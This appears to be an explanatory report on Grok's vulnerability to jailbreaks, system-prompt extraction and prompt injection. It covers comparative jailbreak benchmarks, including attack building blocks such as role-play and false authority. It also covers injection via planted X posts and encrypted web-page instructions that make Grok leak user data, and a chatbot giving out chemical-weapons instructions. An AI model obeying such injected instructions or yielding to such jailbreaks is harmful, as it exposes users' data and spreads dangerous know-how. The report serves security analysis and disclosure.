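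Even with the same grader and procedure, the choice of attacks can determine a model's score. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models, and the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. With only three or four hand-picked attacks, as in Adversa's tests, GPT-5.1 could have looked either very secure or very vulnerable.

### Like-for-like tests in 2026

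Testing whether someone can jailbreak a model no longer separates good safeguards from bad ones. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found jailbreaks for every leading system it tested. The effort required differed, and within six months the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, expresses the effort needed to jailbreak a model as a price. In July 2026, the researchers ran the same attacks on four leading models. They broke known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false authority and unusual encodings. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these blocks and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak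 if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
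| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For cyber threats alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the zeros for Claude and GPT don't rule out successful attacks on them.

Still, this is the best available comparison of Grok with its rivals. Its results resemble Adversa's from February 2025 in that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted common jailbreaks, while xAI's and Google's often did not. In September 2026, 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, based on continuous red-teaming of many models, also listed Grok first among the model families that testers had jailbroken most over the previous six months.

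Timm and colleagues also compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3 using the same method, so their results are better evidence of change than the scattered percentages from earlier years. The experts' combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. xAI had singled out biological weapons as a priority in its model cards, so the drop may be the result of deliberate work. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and the random search found more overall on Grok 4.5.

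## What xAI said and did, and how the report was received

The two main articles on Adversa's report, Tangermann's in Futurism and ZDNET's *Yikes*, include no reply from xAI. No public reply has turned up elsewhere, though xAI may have written to the firm privately. xAI often did not respond to reporters. Six days after Adversa's report, Nolan (2025) covered a different Grok 3 problem in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, and xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment made outside working hours. In July 2026 it did not respond to Axios about Mindgard's image jailbreak. We can therefore infer little from the missing reply about what xAI thought of Adversa's findings.

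xAI did speak and act on leaked prompts and harmful answers in the days and months that followed. None of this answers Adversa by name.

### Is a leaked system prompt a security flaw?

Polyakov told Tangermann that the prompt leak was "a different level of risk" from a jailbreak. He argued that a leak gives attackers "the blueprint of how the model thinks" and makes later attacks much easier.

Five days after the report, Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, took nearly the opposite position. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," he wrote on X, because users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. According to Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk’s Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, he was defending the company in the row over mentions of Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt, not discussing Adversa.

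If xAI never meant the prompt to be secret, Adversa got around an obstacle but didn't steal anything. But Adversa's plain request for the prompt had failed, and within days users found a line in it telling Grok never to display it. In *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), The Decoder said this contradicted Babuschkin's claim to transparency. Babuschkin said the line kept Grok from dropping its instructions into answers by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, partly accepted this in *Grok Grok* (2025), but pointed out that xAI could simply have told Grok to discuss its guidelines only when a user asked.

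The line was a weak barrier in any case. When Futurism asked Grok for its instructions the following week, Grok gave them.

"How the model thinks" is also too strong, because most of a model's behavior comes from training, which the prompt doesn't reveal. Polyakov's argument works better as the narrower claim that if a company puts a safety fix in the prompt, anyone who reads the prompt can see exactly what the fix covers. For example, that same week, after Grok 3 said that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty, xAI added a line telling it that an AI is not allowed to make that choice. Mowshowitz noted that the line addressed the exact question that was going viral, and that tiny variations on the question got past it. Reading the prompt made this weakness obvious, but users could also have found it by trying a few rewordings.

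On the other hand, users found the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump by getting Grok to show its prompt, and xAI then removed that instruction. If the prompt had been well protected, the instruction might have stayed in place much longer.

xAI went further in May 2025, after an unauthorized prompt change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" unprompted in replies on X. The company announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. It was now giving everyone the kind of text that Adversa had presented as a leak three months earlier. In the statement, which Medialternatives' *Chatbot tales* quotes, xAI also admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised additional checks and a monitoring team working around the clock.

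In July 2025 the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that an official explanation of Grok's recent antisemitic posts blamed a line of the prompt that did not appear in the published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he urged it to automate the process.

Willison also passed on an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a $300-a-month plan, would not show its prompt, and that its replies confirmed the prompt forbade it. He then added in two updates that a display bug might have hidden the text, and that an apparent example of Heavy's prompt might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, picked up in a search. He concluded that it was impossible to tell. Grok 4 Heavy apparently withheld its prompt from at least one user, but that is weak evidence that xAI had abandoned openness as a policy.

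A later case gives Babuschkin's explanation some support. After xAI released the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, Willison found a prompt in it that still told the model not to reveal the prompt to users. Anyone could now read that prompt in the public code, so the instruction may have been left over from before the release.

### The chemical-weapons complaint

xAI's clearest response to complaints about harmful answers came in the case of Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur who describes himself as an AI evangelist. In the week after the launch, Ekenstam wrote on X that Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, along with a list of suppliers. He said in a video that he and about nine other people had been trying to reach xAI to have it take some things down or "just turn it off" for a while, according to The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’*.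 Another AI expert complained that the Grok team wasn't listening to messages and resolved to "make it trend" instead.

After the outcry, xAI added guardrails. Ekenstam said they seemed to work at first, but that it was "still possible to work around some of it", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), also says that Grok could still provide such information after xAI added safeguards. The monitor classified the case as an incident rather than a hazard because Grok had already given out the instructions. But the entry is based on press coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm Ekenstam's account.

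VentureBeat treated the account as an allegation, but xAI evidently thought the complaint was serious enough to act on. Neither VentureBeat nor The Daily Dot mentions Ekenstam using a jailbreak, which again raises the possibility that Grok 3 would have answered Adversa's questions without one.

There is no way to tell whether Adversa's report contributed to the new guardrails. The report had been public for several days and covered in the technology press before the documented fix, but the fix followed a viral complaint. That timing and Ekenstam's own account suggest that xAI was reacting to posts on X.

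### A risk framework that left out Grok 3

xAI had a draft policy for this kind of misuse, dated 20 February 2025, two days after Adversa's report. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the company wrote that Grok "would apply heightened safeguards" to requests that carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Its examples included requests for step-by-step instructions for committing mass violence. xAI also promised red-teaming.

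However, the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". It did not cover Grok 3, the model Adversa and Ekenstam had used, because Grok 3 was already on sale.

Even a version of the draft that covered Grok 3 would have applied to few of Adversa's requests. Extracting DMT and disposing of a body are crimes, but they have nothing to do with mass violence. The bomb request comes closer, but xAI could have relied on another provision, which exempted information that was readily available elsewhere, as general instructions for a crude bomb arguably are. Ekenstam's complaint, however, concerned chemical weapons, which are among the threats the draft names. xAI was adding guardrails against them to its current model days after it had promised heightened safeguards against them in a future model.

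By 20 August the document was no longer labeled a draft. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which has the same date as the last update of the Grok 4 model card, xAI stated that it monitors how the public uses Grok on X and responds rapidly when risks appear. This is a fair description of the Ekenstam case. It also relies on users to find dangerous answers after release and post them, which someone who wants instructions for a real attack has good reason not to do.

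In December xAI issued a version under a new title, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), keeping much of August's wording on malicious use. xAI warns there that models could help people get past obstacles to weapons development by automating "knowledge compilation". This warning is in tension with the exemption in the February draft, which depended on whether information was already available, not on how much work a model saves by collecting it.

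### Reports from other researchers

Adversa's report also raised the practical problem of where to send such findings. The day it came out, Goldman wrote in Fortune that there was no way to report flaws in an AI model's unexpected behavior, and no public database of them like those other software has had for decades. Researchers who did reach xAI had mixed results.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported a set of weaknesses, mostly prompt injections, to xAI in 2024. *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes hidden instructions that took effect only for chosen users or for a whole region, because Grok's prompt included details about the user. On X's iPhone app, an attacker could use an injection to leak a user's data.

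Rehberger spent several weeks answering xAI's questions about severity and impact. xAI then closed every issue as "Informational", a label that security teams generally use for reports they don't intend to treat as vulnerabilities. Willison quoted this outcome in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* and wrote that xAI didn't seem to be taking the problem seriously. A leak of user data is much harder to dismiss than a manipulated answer, which a company can reasonably decide is not a security flaw because the user may notice that it is wrong.

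Grok 3 still had this problem when it was released. In *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, published on 23 February 2025, Willison (2025) described X as one of the most hostile settings he could imagine for a model, because Grok apparently searched posts for every reply and anyone can write a post. He cited a user, Fabian Stelzer, who had planted instructions in posts that Grok obeyed whenever someone used an unusual keyword. The demonstration was harmless, but it was direct evidence of the danger that Polyakov had illustrated with an imagined email agent the week before.

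xAI did talk to a critic of Grok 4, the independent tester who wrote *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) and who got dangerous answers mostly by asking for them. The tester spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff on 16 July and passed on further details. The keyword filters had appeared by the previous day, and the tester saw no sign of additional fixes after the conversation.

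The best-documented case is a later Adversa finding, in which a web page made Grok leak a user's data, though the account comes from Adversa. The attacker hides encrypted instructions in the page, which text-scanning filters cannot read, and the user only has to ask Grok for a summary. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the firm reported the flaw on 3 June 2026, to xAI directly and through the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no answer. The attack still worked on 19 August, 11 weeks after the first report.

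The firm published the next day and withheld the working attack text. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication.

Adversa gave xAI far more time before the 2026 post than before the 2025 report, which came out one day after Grok 3's release. The firm still had a commercial interest, as the 2026 post promotes its own platform as able to stop such attacks on coding agents. But xAI can dispute dates and an acknowledged report more easily than an adjective such as "very weak".

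Like xAI, Google showed little interest in jailbreak reports. Its disclosure program excludes them, so Adversa never reported the related attack on Gemini. By August that attack succeeded much less often, but Adversa couldn't say whether this was because of new filters or a new model.

In these cases, xAI responded fastest to problems that were public and embarrassing and that it could hide with a line in the prompt or a simple filter. It was slower to address flaws in how Grok handles untrusted text, or didn't address them at all. Those flaws are harder to fix, since a filter against one attack leaves the model just as vulnerable to the next. The sample is skewed, because researchers write angry posts about reports that a company ignores, and a flaw that xAI fixed promptly may never have become news.

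### The reception

The press mostly took Adversa's findings at face value. Tangermann called Grok 3 "a cybersecurity disaster waiting to happen". ZDNET repeated the firm's claim that the detail in Grok's answers was "unlike in any previous reasoning model", and linked the report to the Trump administration's removal of AI rules. Neither article quoted an outside expert on Adversa's method, though ZDNET did mention that the firm didn't consider the test exhaustive.

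Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict based on examples that users had posted. He called Grok 3 "trivial to fully jailbreak" and wrote that it would explain almost anything it knew "on the slightest provocation", including an insult or a false claim about who was chatting with it. He also complained that xAI had published no model card for Grok 3, which left outsiders "totally in the dark" on safety. A handful of screenshots from a small firm carried more weight than they otherwise would have because there was nothing from xAI to compare them with.

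He was less alarmed about the consequences because Grok 3 was a closed model that ran only on xAI's servers, so xAI could patch it within hours or, in an emergency, withdraw it. Nobody can do that with an open model once people have downloaded copies. He hoped no one would do real damage in the short time before a fix.

This is a good argument about how long a weakness lasts, and it justifies worrying less about Grok 3 than about an equally capable open model with the same gaps. But it depends on the company making patches that are hard to bypass. Ekenstam could still get around some of the new guardrails, and the death-penalty fix failed when the wording changed slightly. A patch also can't take back instructions that Grok has already given someone.

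Other users liked Grok 3 for the same permissiveness. Mowshowitz described many people responding to the chemical-weapons posts with approval, or with indifference because they thought the knowledge would spread anyway. VentureBeat suggested that a model with fewer guardrails might appeal to businesses in fields such as entertainment and sexual health. Nolan reported that xAI's FAQ page advertised an "Unhinged Mode" whose answers were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". The safety complaints did not visibly hurt the launch, and Grok went to the top of Apple's app store. To users who liked the permissiveness, Adversa's report was evidence that the product worked as advertised. But much of their enthusiasm did not distinguish a chatbot that swears or discusses taboo subjects from one that helps to build weapons, though a user can want the first without wanting the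 second.

Within a week, a different story was getting more attention than the jailbreaks. On 23 February a user posted the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump. Babuschkin blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". A former xAI engineer asked publicly whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. Mowshowitz praised xAI for admitting the change and reversing it quickly, but thought the employee had in fact absorbed the company's culture.

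VentureBeat's article leads with the instruction about Musk and Trump, in both its headline and its opening, and Ekenstam's chemical-weapons complaint comes well down the page. The article explains that the instruction was so damaging because xAI had restricted what Grok could repeat about its owner while leaving it permissive on almost everything else, including weapons. Musk had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot, so the instruction made him look like a hypocrite, while weak refusals only made Grok look like the unfiltered product he had advertised.

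The instruction came to light through the same kind of prompt disclosure that Adversa had reported on 18 February. Adversa had presented the extraction itself as the news, and few people took up the story. Five days later, the public cared about the prompt's contents. PolitiFact still cited the episode in July 2025, when it tried to explain why Grok had begun praising Hitler.
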